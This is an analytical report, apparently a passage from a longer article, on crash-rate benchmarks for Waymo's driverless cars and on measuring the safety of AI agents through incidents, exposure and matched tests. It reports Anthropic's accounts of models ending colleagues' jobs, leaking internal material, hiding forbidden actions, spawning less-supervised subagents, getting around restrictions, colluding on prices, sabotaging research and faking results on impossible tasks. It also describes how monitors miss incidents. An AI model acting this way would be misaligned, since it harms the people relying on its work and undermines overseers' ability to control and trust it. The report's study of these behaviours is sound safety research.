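Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes. The ratio for the city began below 1 and rose as the service spread to the busier north-east. In the Phoenix area, the ratio for police-reported crashes was 1.01 for an early fleet that stayed in the suburb of Chandler and 1.14 for the later fleet, which also went downtown. Waymo therefore sent its cars onto harder streets over time, much as the hospital in Dresden gave its trainees harder operations.

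Waymo adopted the reweighting for its published figures in October 2024. Release notes from Waymo (2025) show that the reweighting raised the human benchmark for injury crashes by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. Removing an adjustment of that size from the 2026 benchmark would cut Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 77%. The change is small because the cars' crash rate is far below both benchmarks. A car with the same crash rate as the ordinary human average would gain a 22% advantage from the same reweighting.

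Crash rates also vary with the time of day. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, combined crash records with hourly traffic data and studied 127 million Waymo miles up to September 2025. It found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. were about two to six times the average. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), only 1.5% of human mileage falls in these hours, and the share of driving done overnight is four times as large for Waymo's fleet as for the average person.

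People who drove in the same places and at the same hours as Waymo's cars would crash at 1.41 to 1.71 times the average rate. Compared with that benchmark, the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes. Compared with the average rate, the reduction would be between 69% and 75%.

Matching by hour adjusts for more than difficulty, however. Late-night drivers are more often drunk or tired, so the adjustment also compares self-driving cars with less capable drivers. Some of the extra danger does affect the self-driving cars, since drunk drivers can hit them too. To separate the two effects, researchers would need the crash rates of sober, rested drivers at the same hours.

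### Independent results and criticism

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger's *Rise of the machines* (2026) is a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. The researchers read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They judged that 22% met this standard, including 64 that involved Waymo cars operating without a driver. Those cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

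The cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Rear-end collisions make up about half of the injury crashes in Waymo's latest figures. Better software can do little to prevent some of these crashes, because another driver caused them.

The results in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) varied more by city than Waymo's did. The cars' crash rates were 76% lower than people's in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than Waymo's 90%, but IIHS included crashes that damaged only property. Police records in California miss many of these, which makes human drivers there look safer. IIHS also used regional mileage. If its San Francisco benchmark should be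 multiplied by 1.38, the correction Chen and colleagues found for police-reported crashes, the cars' crash rate there was 53% lower than people's.

The IIHS study still relies on Waymo for its mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had previously worked with Waymo researchers to write a checklist for such studies. But the IIHS researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count, and they also found a large difference.

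Another criticism is that the human average is too easy to beat because, as Goodall (2021) points out in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, it includes drunk and distracted driving. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the change from present conditions, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. Waymo's figures are therefore good evidence that its cars are safer than current traffic, but weaker evidence that they are safer than a sober, attentive driver.

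*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars, so the age of people's cars explains little of the difference. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared driverless cars with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, who do similar work. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the Uber drivers, but Cruise, then a rival, had a significantly higher one.

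The correction for unreported human crashes is also questionable, because it is a national estimate and reporting varies from place to place. Without it, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would be about 74%. Without the reweighting by place as well, it would be about 66%.

Robotaxis sometimes travel empty, which reduces injuries because there is nobody inside to hurt. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries to people outside the car, and that crashes in which an airbag inflated, which can happen without a passenger, are down by the same 82%. Empty driving also adds to the miles used to calculate the crash rate. Fitzgerald (2026) cites a report that Waymo's cars spend nearly 15% more time driving empty than Uber and Lyft cars with human drivers. A rate per passenger trip would be somewhat less favourable to Waymo, but a difference of this size couldn't cancel an 82% advantage.

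### Freeways, new cities and bad weather

Waymo's raw injury rate has risen as its service has grown, from the 0.41 injury crashes per million miles that Kusano and colleagues reported up to October 2023 to 0.67 in the latest figures. The earlier rate is too uncertain to show that harder driving caused the rise, because it came from about three crashes in 7.14 million miles, and the true rate could have been anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.2. Waymo has also started to count injuries of unknown severity. Its advantage over human drivers was similar in both periods, at 85% and 82%, although the benchmarks differ.

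More recent figures show no sign that Waymo's safety advantage is shrinking. EVwire reports that, up to March 2026, Waymo's cars had 707 fewer injury crashes than the benchmark predicted, a reduction of 82%. By June the difference had risen to 841. If Waymo didn't revise its earlier counts, the cars had 80% to 86% fewer injury crashes than predicted between April and June.

Waymo says that its safety held up as it expanded to airports and new cities. The figures for Atlanta, which Waymo (2026) first included in June, support this for one city. The rate there is based on only about seven injury crashes, but more than 50 would be expected at the benchmark rate. Waymo gives no separate rate for airports.

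It also hasn't published a crash rate for freeways, saying its cars have driven too few miles there. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) have already prepared human benchmarks for the comparison. People have 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways, so by that measure freeways should be easier.

Waymo had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones, California called the cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from its freeways. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals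 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

A car that enters a closed lane and hits nothing doesn't add to the crash rate, so a fleet can have very few crashes and still drive dangerously. The incidents also suggest that different things are difficult for people and machines. Freeways are usually safer than city streets for human drivers, but human crash rates don't measure how hard it is for a particular computer system to recognize a closed lane.

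Published figures contain even less about weather. The cities in Waymo's data get little snow, so neither its crash rates nor the human benchmarks cover it. Chen and colleagues found no data on how much people drive in severe weather, so they couldn't adjust for it. Waymo breaks its results down by city and type of crash, and its researchers have compared different hours of the day, but it doesn't publish separate crash rates for heavy rain.

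These rates also don't show how cautious the cars are, because the company chooses their roads, within limits that regulators set.

### Denominators for software agents

Most self-driving companies don't publish enough data for anyone to calculate their crash rates. US regulators require them to report crashes but not mileage, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) could calculate rates only for Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data but can't show which company's cars crash more often.

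As with car crashes, a count of databases deleted by AI agents that write code or manage files means little without the number of tasks in which the agents could have deleted one. Dividing by exposure still doesn't make a comparison valid if the operating conditions differ, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues. For a software agent, these conditions would include its tools, its permissions and how closely a person was watching. The comparison would need to be with people or other agents doing similar tasks under the same conditions.

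Agents' actions are easy to log, so a developer could record much of this. Choosing a unit of exposure is harder, because one task may take a single command and another thousands. For software agents in everyday use, no developer appears to publish a record that combines total exposure, a description of the conditions and a matched comparison.

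## Records of AI agents given harder work with less supervision

Anthropic has published part of such a record for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its staff began using in February 2026 and that it released only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. In its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and behaviour, Anthropic calls it the best-aligned model it had released, meaning the one that behaved most nearly as its developers intended. Anthropic also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

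Anthropic explains how both could be true by comparing mountaineering guides. A careful, seasoned guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire seasoned guides for harder climbs and these guides can take them to the most dangerous and remote places. The added danger of those climbs can outweigh the guide's greater caution.

This argument works only if the model is more cautious than its predecessors, its work is more dangerous, and the added danger outweighs the added caution. Records of everyday use can help establish how dangerous the work is, but they are poor evidence of the model's caution because the work and the supervision change along with the model.

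### How a more cautious model can do more harm

Anthropic gives three reasons why greater capability increases the risk. The table shows which part of the problem each one affects.

| Reason | What changes |
|---|---|
| A more capable model does more harm when it misbehaves or badly misunderstands a request | Stakes |
| It often uses methods that the average user finds harder to follow | Supervision, because people notice fewer problems |
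| People can usefully give it more autonomy and more powerful tools, and so have less reason to watch it closely | Supervision, and also stakes, because a mistake can reach more systems |

Difficulty, meaning how likely a task is to go wrong, is separate from all of these. The comparison with a guide combines difficulty and stakes, because a remote mountain face is both harder to climb and a worse place to fall. Difficulty does matter in the incidents that Anthropic describes, which generally happened while the model was attempting a hard task. The model most often tried to get around a restriction when it lacked the access a task required, or when an outage or a bug blocked it.

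The reasons combine to determine the total harm, which is the number of tasks multiplied by the chance of a harmful action on each task, the chance that nobody stops it in time, and the average harm it then does. The figures here are invented.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful actions attempted | 100 | 50 |
| Share that nobody stops in time | 20% | 40% |
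| Harmful actions completed | 20 | 20 |
| Average harm from each | 1 | 3 |
| Total harm | 20 | 60 |

The newer model attempts half as many harmful actions but does three times as much harm. Both models complete 20 harmful actions, so someone who counted only those might conclude that nothing had changed. If people also gave the newer model twice as many tasks, its count would double, although the model would be no less cautious.

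Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion to the system card, similarly separates whether the model would attempt something harmful from whether such an attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security.

### Incidents in Anthropic's internal use

Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents while its staff used the model. Nearly all of them, including all the most severe, involved earlier versions. In one incident, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it ended all the similar jobs other people were running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it posted internal technical material publicly against the user's wishes. In a few rare cases, it took actions it appeared to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide them.

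Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish the user's task by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. It attributes the risk to the model's greater capability and the new uses this allowed, rather than to a decline in alignment. It reports that even the early versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leading model.

However, the timing of the incidents suggests that the model's behaviour also mattered. Anthropic changed the training several times with these incidents in mind, and then saw very few with the final version. If staff gave that version as much work as earlier versions, and of the same kind, then harder work can't fully explain the earlier incidents. An early version could be safer than Opus 4.6 on any given task and still be considerably less safe than the final version.

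There is no figure for how much work each version did. Suppose there were 36 incidents and the earlier versions did 90% of the work. About 32 of the incidents would then involve earlier versions even if the final version behaved no better. Only six weeks passed between the start of widespread internal use and the publication of the system card.

Anthropic gives a count of incidents but not the number of tasks, their difficulty, the model's access or how closely people were watching. It also gives no matching count for Opus 4.6, so readers can't tell whether incidents became more common, let alone why.

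Anthropic publishes some rates from its automated monitoring of internal use. Attempts to get round restrictions appeared in less than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model), and clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002%. The rate per task can be higher, because one long task can involve hundreds of completions. If 0.01% of completions contained an attempt to get round a restriction, spread evenly, about 2% of tasks with 200 completions would include at least one.

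Anthropic reports attempts to hide forbidden actions in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding agent, and it found no clear case with the final version. The lack of clear cases is encouraging only if the final version produced several million transcripts. If that version still tried to hide such actions at an average rate of one in a million transcripts, a perfect search of one million would find nothing 37% of the time.

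The count also depends on how well Anthropic detects incidents. In one branch of the monitoring system, a second filter discards 95% of the transcripts that the first stage flags, and about 30 summaries a week reach a researcher. According to Anthropic, this filter discarded two flagged incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The company had also improved its monitoring since it released Opus 4.6. Better monitoring detects more incidents, so a newer model can appear to misbehave more often even if it doesn't.

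### Behaviour that tests before release didn't reveal

Anthropic tested the model for signs of misalignment for 24 hours before giving staff general access to it as an agent. The tests revealed no coherent harmful goals, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in real work. It occurred in long sessions on computers connected to a network, which Anthropic had difficulty imitating in its automated tests. A day of testing by a small group also couldn't cover the variety of tasks that staff would soon assign.

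A test on a deliberately flawed model showed the same weakness. Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code, but only after people had used it several times with the same file of saved notes. The company's audit missed the problem, although its monitoring of everyday use could detect the behaviour. Such a model would have done no harm in Anthropic's ordinary work at the time, because nobody there used models that way, but a new tool could have changed this. A model's good record on one mix of tasks is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

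### What the risk rating measures

Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating covers actions that could make a later catastrophe more likely, such as sabotaging safety research or copying the model to an outside computer. It excludes deliberate misuse by people and honest mistakes, so an agent that accidentally deleted colleagues' files every week would not affect it much.

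The rating is also Anthropic's judgement based on several kinds of evidence, not a measured rate. The company expects that a much more capable model with the same tendencies would get a higher rating. It concludes that safeguards have to improve as models do, or the risk will grow.

A developer may also raise a risk rating because it has become less sure of its evidence, without having found that its models are less cautious or their work more dangerous. In June 2026, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, as very low. It raised the rating to low for Claude Mythos 5.1, citing its greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

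### Whether people watch capable agents less

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's models. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approval requests in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work between one stop and the next), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

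Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. In either case, automatic approval is a poor measure of supervision unless we also know how often people intervene.

These figures compare new users with experienced ones, not weaker models with stronger ones. Anthropic's internal data fit the guide comparison better. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. We would expect this if people trusted a better agent more. But employees were gaining experience with the tool over the same period, and the product around the model was also changing.

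How long Claude Code works without stopping also gives only partial support. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Anthropic points out that the increase was smooth, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump with each release. Users' growing trust and ambition probably explain part of the increase.

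Experience leads people to delegate more in some products but not in others. In its March Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that long-standing users of the chat service Claude.ai were less likely than newer ones to hand over a whole task with little discussion. They more often worked through it with the model in several steps.

The evidence that people supervise complex work less is clearer. Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. One likely reason is that people don't want to approve hundreds of steps one at a time. By contrast, the hospital in Thailand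 described earlier added a senior colleague to help its surgeon when it expected an operation to be complex.

Complex work isn't necessarily dangerous, however. When Claude scored the actions for risk and autonomy, few groups of actions scored high on both, and many of the riskiest appeared to be security tests. Only 0.8% of all actions seemed irreversible. The data up to early 2026 therefore offer much stronger support for the claim that agents did harder work with less supervision than for the claim that this work had high stakes. Mythos Preview's work inside Anthropic may well have been an exception that the averages hide.

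Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that its automatic-review mode interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats. In that mode, software checks some of the agent's actions and may refer them to the user, so the figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 9%, which is the share of turns in which the user interrupts the agent. Anthropic also cites two academic studies from 2025. Sarkar found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by an agent, which fits the pattern in Claude Code. Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and found that agents in commercial use tended to be simple and supervised by humans.

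### Whether more capable models get harder work

People choose stronger models for more valuable tasks. In February 2026, Opus was the most capable of Anthropic's generally available model classes. Anthropic estimated the value of each task from the average hourly wage of American workers who do it. For every additional $10 of hourly wage, Opus's share of conversations on Claude.ai rose by 1.5 percentage points. Among businesses using the API, which connects their own software to the models, it rose by 2.8 points. All the models were available at the same time, so growth in the number of users can't explain this pattern.

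Wages are only a rough guide to difficulty, since a well-paid lawyer also writes routine letters. They are an even rougher guide to stakes, because a mistake in a nurse's medication list could do more harm than one in an expensive marketing plan.

The evidence over time is mixed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%. The estimated value of building new software rose by about 43% and that of fixing faults by 32%, so the overall rise wasn't only due to a shift towards more expensive kinds of work. The share of sessions spent operating software, including deploying it and monitoring live systems, grew from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in this work can affect other people immediately,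 so the stakes may have risen too.

Success rates in Claude Code rose over the same months, so better agents seem to have helped people do harder work and fail less often.

On Claude.ai, by contrast, the average task became slightly easier as the models improved. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the education needed to understand people's requests fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the time a person would need to do the task alone fell by about two minutes. The share of conversations that were personal grew from 35% to 42%. The average wage linked to a task fell from $49.3 an hour in January 2025 to $47.9 in February 2026, but among API customers it rose to $50.7, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

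Anthropic attributes the fall on Claude.ai mainly to new users with simple questions, such as sports results, and to programmers moving their work to other products. Each existing user could have brought harder tasks every month while the average task became easier. So more capable agents get harder work from some users and in some products, but not across AI use as a whole.

### Success on tasks that users choose

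When users choose the tasks, a success rate reflects their judgement as well as the model's ability. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) show how much difference this might make. They used conversations from November 2025 to estimate a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts.

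Among API customers, Claude succeeded at about 60% of tasks that would take a person less than an hour and about 45% of those that would take five hours or more. The fitted line reaches 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell so slowly with task length that the line would reach 50% only at about 19 hours. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gives every model the same software tasks. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released before these conversations took place, reaches 50% at two hours.

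Suppose that a model can do 80% of one kind of ten-hour task, such as converting a program to another language, but only 10% of another kind, such as finding an obscure fault. On a test with equal numbers of each, it succeeds 45% of the time, so its time horizon is below ten hours. Users soon learn what it does well, so three quarters of the ten-hour tasks they give it are conversions. They see the same model succeed 62.5% of the time, which implies a time horizon above ten hours.

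Users of a chat service can also divide a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way, which Appel and colleagues suggest as a reason for the much longer estimate on Claude.ai. That estimate then reflects what a person and a model can do together. The 19 hours is also an extrapolation, and Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so it is much less certain than the 3.5 hours.

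For the same reason, a better model may not have a better record. Suppose that a new model can do 90% of the conversions and 40% of the fault-finding. On the fixed test, its success rate is 65%, an improvement of 20 percentage points. If users respond by giving it equal numbers of each task, its success rate in use is also 65%, but that is only 2.5 points higher than before. Appel and colleagues warn that their measure might not improve as models become more capable, because people may start giving the models harder versions of the same work.

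The same report contains a reversal much like Simpson's paradox. Claude succeeded less often in countries where people's requests required more education to understand. Among American states, it succeeded more often where requests required more education, but this relationship disappeared after adjustment for income and other factors. Appel and colleagues suggest that people in more educated countries attempt harder tasks.

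### Experienced users before and after adjustment

Anthropic adjusted for the choice of task in its March report. Conversations were about five percentage points more likely to succeed when the user had signed up at least six months earlier. When the researchers compared users doing the same narrowly defined task, the difference shrank to about three points. It was about four points after they also adjusted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

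In the first worked example, harder work made the expert look worse. Here, the choice of tasks seems to have made experienced users look better, accounting for about two of the original five points, so they had, on balance, chosen tasks at which Claude was more likely to succeed, even though their requests took more education to understand. A task can be advanced for a person and still suit the model well, as many programming tasks do.

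The remaining three or four points may reflect skill in using the model, which would be a difference between users and not in the model. But people who got poor results may also have given up before they reached six months, much as less successful surgeons left practice.

### Who chooses an agent's tasks

Unlike climbers, AI agents rarely choose their tasks, so the difficulty of their work is weak evidence of how cautious they are. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and when the work was finished. Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

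When Mythos Preview gets harder work than Opus 4.6 did, that is evidence about the people who assign the work. They may have become less cautious, or they may have correctly decided that the new model could handle it. A cautious mountaineering guide will sometimes look at the forecast and refuse to set out. An agent can refuse a request too, but it doesn't usually choose its users or tasks.

In sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16 actions per instruction, compared with about eight in sessions where the user kept control of the details. An agent that decides what to do next for hours at a time is choosing part of its own work, so the danger of that work is better evidence of how cautious it is than the danger of work assigned by a user.

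An agent's choice of method can be informative even when someone else chose the task. The researcher who wanted to stop one job left the model to decide how. Stopping only that job would have met the request, but the model used a method that affected everyone. According to Anthropic, in less than 0.01% of completions the model started other agents with fewer restrictions than the user probably intended. In those cases the model was choosing how much supervision there would be, which is close to what we want to know about a guide.

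Pilots and AI agents can choose a harmful method by mistake. Pilots who fly on into cloud may have misjudged the visibility, and an agent may misunderstand what a command will do. Anthropic uses the word "reckless" when a model appears to ignore obvious or explicit safety limits, and generally doesn't mean to imply anything about the model's reasoning.

Researchers can look for evidence inside an AI model, which they can't do with a pilot. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during harmful actions and regularly found patterns the company associates with breaking rules, security risks and concealment, even when the model's written reasoning contained no clear sign of them. This suggests some actions weren't simple misunderstandings. Anthropic looked at selected examples of bad behaviour, so its findings don't show how common this was.

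Agents can also stop to ask for help. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. The increase could reflect caution, but complex requests are also often vaguer, and an agent that understands less will need to ask more, just as a less skilled radiologist is right to diagnose pneumonia more often. Anthropic adds that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may affect how often it asks.

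To measure caution from everyday records, researchers would need cases in which an agent had both a safe method and a riskier one available and knew which was riskier. They would also need to count the times it chose the safe method, because incident records leave those out.

### Objections to the guide comparison

Commentators have taken the comparison as a warning about capable models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls Anthropic's statement an admission and summarizes the reason as more capable models doing more harm if they fail. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* concludes that alignment doesn't necessarily make a powerful model safe.

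A critic could object that the comparison is too convenient for developers. They can attribute a drop in incidents to a more cautious model, and more frequent or more serious incidents to harder work. A surgeon could likewise attribute a rising death rate to sicker patients, but hospitals don't accept this explanation without data on the patients.

Researchers can test whether Mythos Preview is more cautious than its predecessors by giving all the models the same tasks, tools and supervision. If it is more cautious, it should do fewer harmful things. If it did more, harder work couldn't explain the difference. In Anthropic's own tests of destructive actions, the new model did better.

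Two outside tests of early versions of Mythos Preview fit the prediction less well. When Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, told models to maximize profit in a simulated business competition, Mythos Preview behaved substantially more aggressively than Opus 4.6. Another outside tester gave models a record of AI research in which they appeared to have already begun undermining the work. Mythos Preview went on undermining it at over double the rate of Opus 4.6. Anthropic considers both situations artificial and not directly applicable to the dangers it was assessing, but treats the results as material. They are evidence that the model was less cautious than its predecessor in at least some circumstances, which readers could miss if told only that it is "best aligned".

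Even if the prediction holds, the developer is still responsible for incidents that happen during harder work. In Anthropic's internal use, the company chose the model's tasks, decided what it could reach and set the level of supervision. If a cautious model caused an incident because it had too much access, the company's decision to grant that access was still a cause. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that it didn't know how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. It advised its partners not to use even the final version where reckless actions could do harm that is hard to reverse.

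Tests that give both models the same tasks also can't show that harder work outweighs greater caution, the most distinctive part of the comparison. To check that, outsiders would need incident rates per task for both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, broken down by difficulty, access and supervision. They could then apply Opus 4.6's rates to Mythos Preview's work to calculate expected incidents, as hospital analysts do for expected deaths.

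## Tests that give different AI models the same tasks

A developer can give an old AI model and a new one the same task, with the same tools, permissions and instructions, and repeat it hundreds of times. Nothing carries over from one run to the next, so practice doesn't affect the results. Surgeons can't be compared this way, because two surgeons can't perform the same operation on the same patient.

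If two models attempt every task in a set, they have the same case mix, and harder work can't explain a difference in their failures. Sending X-rays to whichever radiologist is free achieves this only on average, over many patients. Testers can also repeat a task to estimate how likely a model is to fail it. Hospital records don't allow this for a single patient, because each operation has one outcome, which reveals little about how risky it was. If a model deletes the wrong files in 12 of 100 runs of one task, its risk of doing so on that task is about 12%, and probably between 7% and 20%.

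Even when models are given the same tasks, the mix of tasks can affect which model looks safer. A destructive action is an unauthorized step that harms data, systems or other people's work. Suppose an older model takes one in 2% of file clean-ups and 2% of database changes, while a newer model does so in 0.5% of clean-ups and 4% of database changes. The newer model will look safer unless database changes make up more than about 43% of the test.

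Two models given the same task can also have different numbers of chances to do harm. Andon Labs put Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5, in a simulated market with rival models. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Claude Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to fix prices. Adjusted for the number of emails, its collusion rate was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

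### A simulated production system

Anthropic built a test for Mythos Preview to measure the kind of reckless action its staff had seen in internal use. The model takes over a half-finished job on a system that other people rely on. The job is hard to finish without side effects, time is short, and no human is available for advice. Another AI model simulates the results of each command, so no real system is at risk.

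The test counts a run as destructive if the model disrupts other users or services, and as ineffective if it gives up without looking properly for a safe alternative. Mythos Preview was destructive in 0.3% of runs and ineffective in another 0.5%. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's charts, reports combined rates of 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for the older Opus 4.5.

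A model could avoid all destructive actions by refusing every job, just as a pilot could avoid bad landings in fog by never landing in it. Counting ineffective runs as well makes this visible. Mythos Preview did better than earlier models on both measures. Greater caution alone would normally have led to more abandoned jobs, so the model had probably become more skilled at finding safe methods or recognizing dangerous ones. It may also have become more cautious, but these figures can't show that.

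Instructions also affect the results. In a separate set of more than 100 coding tasks, Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.6 for avoiding destructive or irreversible steps. It almost always avoided irreversible steps when its instructions required approval first. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same instructions for every model.

### Replays from just before a destructive step

Anthropic also searched records of its internal coding sessions for destructive actions, such as deleting files or stopping jobs without permission, by Opus 4.6 and several versions of Mythos Preview. It cut off each record just before the destructive step and had both models choose the next action. Opus 4.6 acted destructively in 40–48% of these replays and Mythos Preview in 18–25%, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*.

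These rates are high because every replay starts at a moment when some model went wrong. Destructive behaviour is much rarer in everyday work. For a later version of the test, Anthropic flagged 1–2% of sessions.

Choosing sessions this way creates a bias, as Anthropic acknowledges. The table shows an extreme, invented case in which three models are equally reckless, but each goes wrong in a different kind of situation.

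| Sessions replayed | Model A is destructive | Model B is destructive | Model C is destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those in which A went wrong | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Those in which B went wrong | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 0% |

A researcher who replayed only A's sessions would conclude that B was perfectly safe. Averaging the results from A's and B's sessions makes A and B look equally safe, but C still looks harmless because nobody collected its mistakes. A new model that has done little work is usually in C's position.

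Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 even on sessions in which a version of Mythos Preview had gone wrong, so this bias can't explain all of its advantage. But Anthropic had changed the training in response to incidents with early versions, so the final version may avoid mistakes of that kind more reliably than equally tempting ones that nobody has seen yet.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic took sessions from several Mythos and Opus versions and averaged the results. Each model could take up to eight actions instead of one, so the test could detect a model that inspected some files before deleting them. Mythos 5 was about as likely to act destructively as Mythos Preview, and both were more likely to do so than Opus 4.8. Even though the tasks were identical, Mythos 5's destructive actions also tended to do more harm because they affected more people, for example by changing a shared database instead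 of local code.

As a sensible precaution, the AI model that judged these replays saw only the actions, not the explanations that accompanied them. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on a serious incident involving Mythos 5. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could see the model's written reasoning, and about half when the reasoning was removed.

### An audit with simulated users

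The broadest of the tests is an automated audit. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote about 1,150 descriptions of situations that might lead a model to misbehave. Two AI investigators each turned every description into a simulated scenario, in which they could play the user, make up the results of commands and go back to try a different approach. This produced about 2,300 investigations for each model tested. A separate judge scored the model on several dozen scales, including one for reckless use of tools.

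Mythos Preview scored better on recklessness than earlier models in Anthropic's audit. Anthropic says that incidents in internal use had still become more frequent, and attributes this mainly to the model's wider use and partly to somewhat worse behaviour in early versions. The audit supports that explanation, because the final version did better when Anthropic controlled the scenarios. In a few investigations, Opus 4.6 and an early version of Mythos Preview took destructive actions without fully disclosing them, but the final version never did.

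This is a looser comparison than a replay because the investigator responds to what each model does, so two conversations that start from the same description soon differ. The results also depend on the investigator's ability. Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at provoking bad behaviour, and could do so in more realistic scenarios. Anthropic therefore used both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 as investigators, and found that models' relative scores were broadly the same with either.

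Petri, a similar public tool, allows comparisons with other developers' models. In 362 investigations per model, an early version of Mythos Preview ranked at or near the top on most safety measures. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for the best results in a later comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Meridian Labs, the non-profit that now maintains Petri. These comparisons cover deception, flattery, help with misuse and misaligned behaviour in general, but have no separate score for destructive actions, so they are only indirect evidence of how reckless other companies' agents are.

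### Tasks with no honest solution

Some tests make the task impossible on purpose. For example, Anthropic might ask a model to forward an email that doesn't exist. The model should tell the user, but some models write a fake email and forward that instead. Mythos Preview took these shortcuts substantially less often than Opus 4.6, and instructions that discouraged them had more effect on it. It also cheated slightly less often than earlier models on a set of impossible coding tasks.

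On a possible task, a skilled model can avoid temptation by finding a proper solution. On an impossible one, skill can't help in that way, so the test shows more directly what a model does when it gets stuck. In everyday use, how often a model breaks rules because it is stuck depends on two things:

rule-breaking per task = chance of getting stuck × chance of breaking a rule when stuck

Suppose an older model gets stuck on 10% of tasks and breaks a rule in 4% of those cases, or 0.4% of all tasks. A newer model gets stuck on only 2% of the same tasks and breaks a rule in 2% of those cases, or 0.04% of all tasks. If people then give the newer model harder work, on which it gets stuck 20% of the time, its overall rate rises to 0.4%. That equals the older model's rate, even though the newer model is still half as likely to break a rule when stuck.

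### Recklessness in successive models

Anthropic's system cards show how recklessness changed as its models became more capable in 2026.

| Model | Capability | Results on tests with fixed tasks or scenarios |
|---|---|---|
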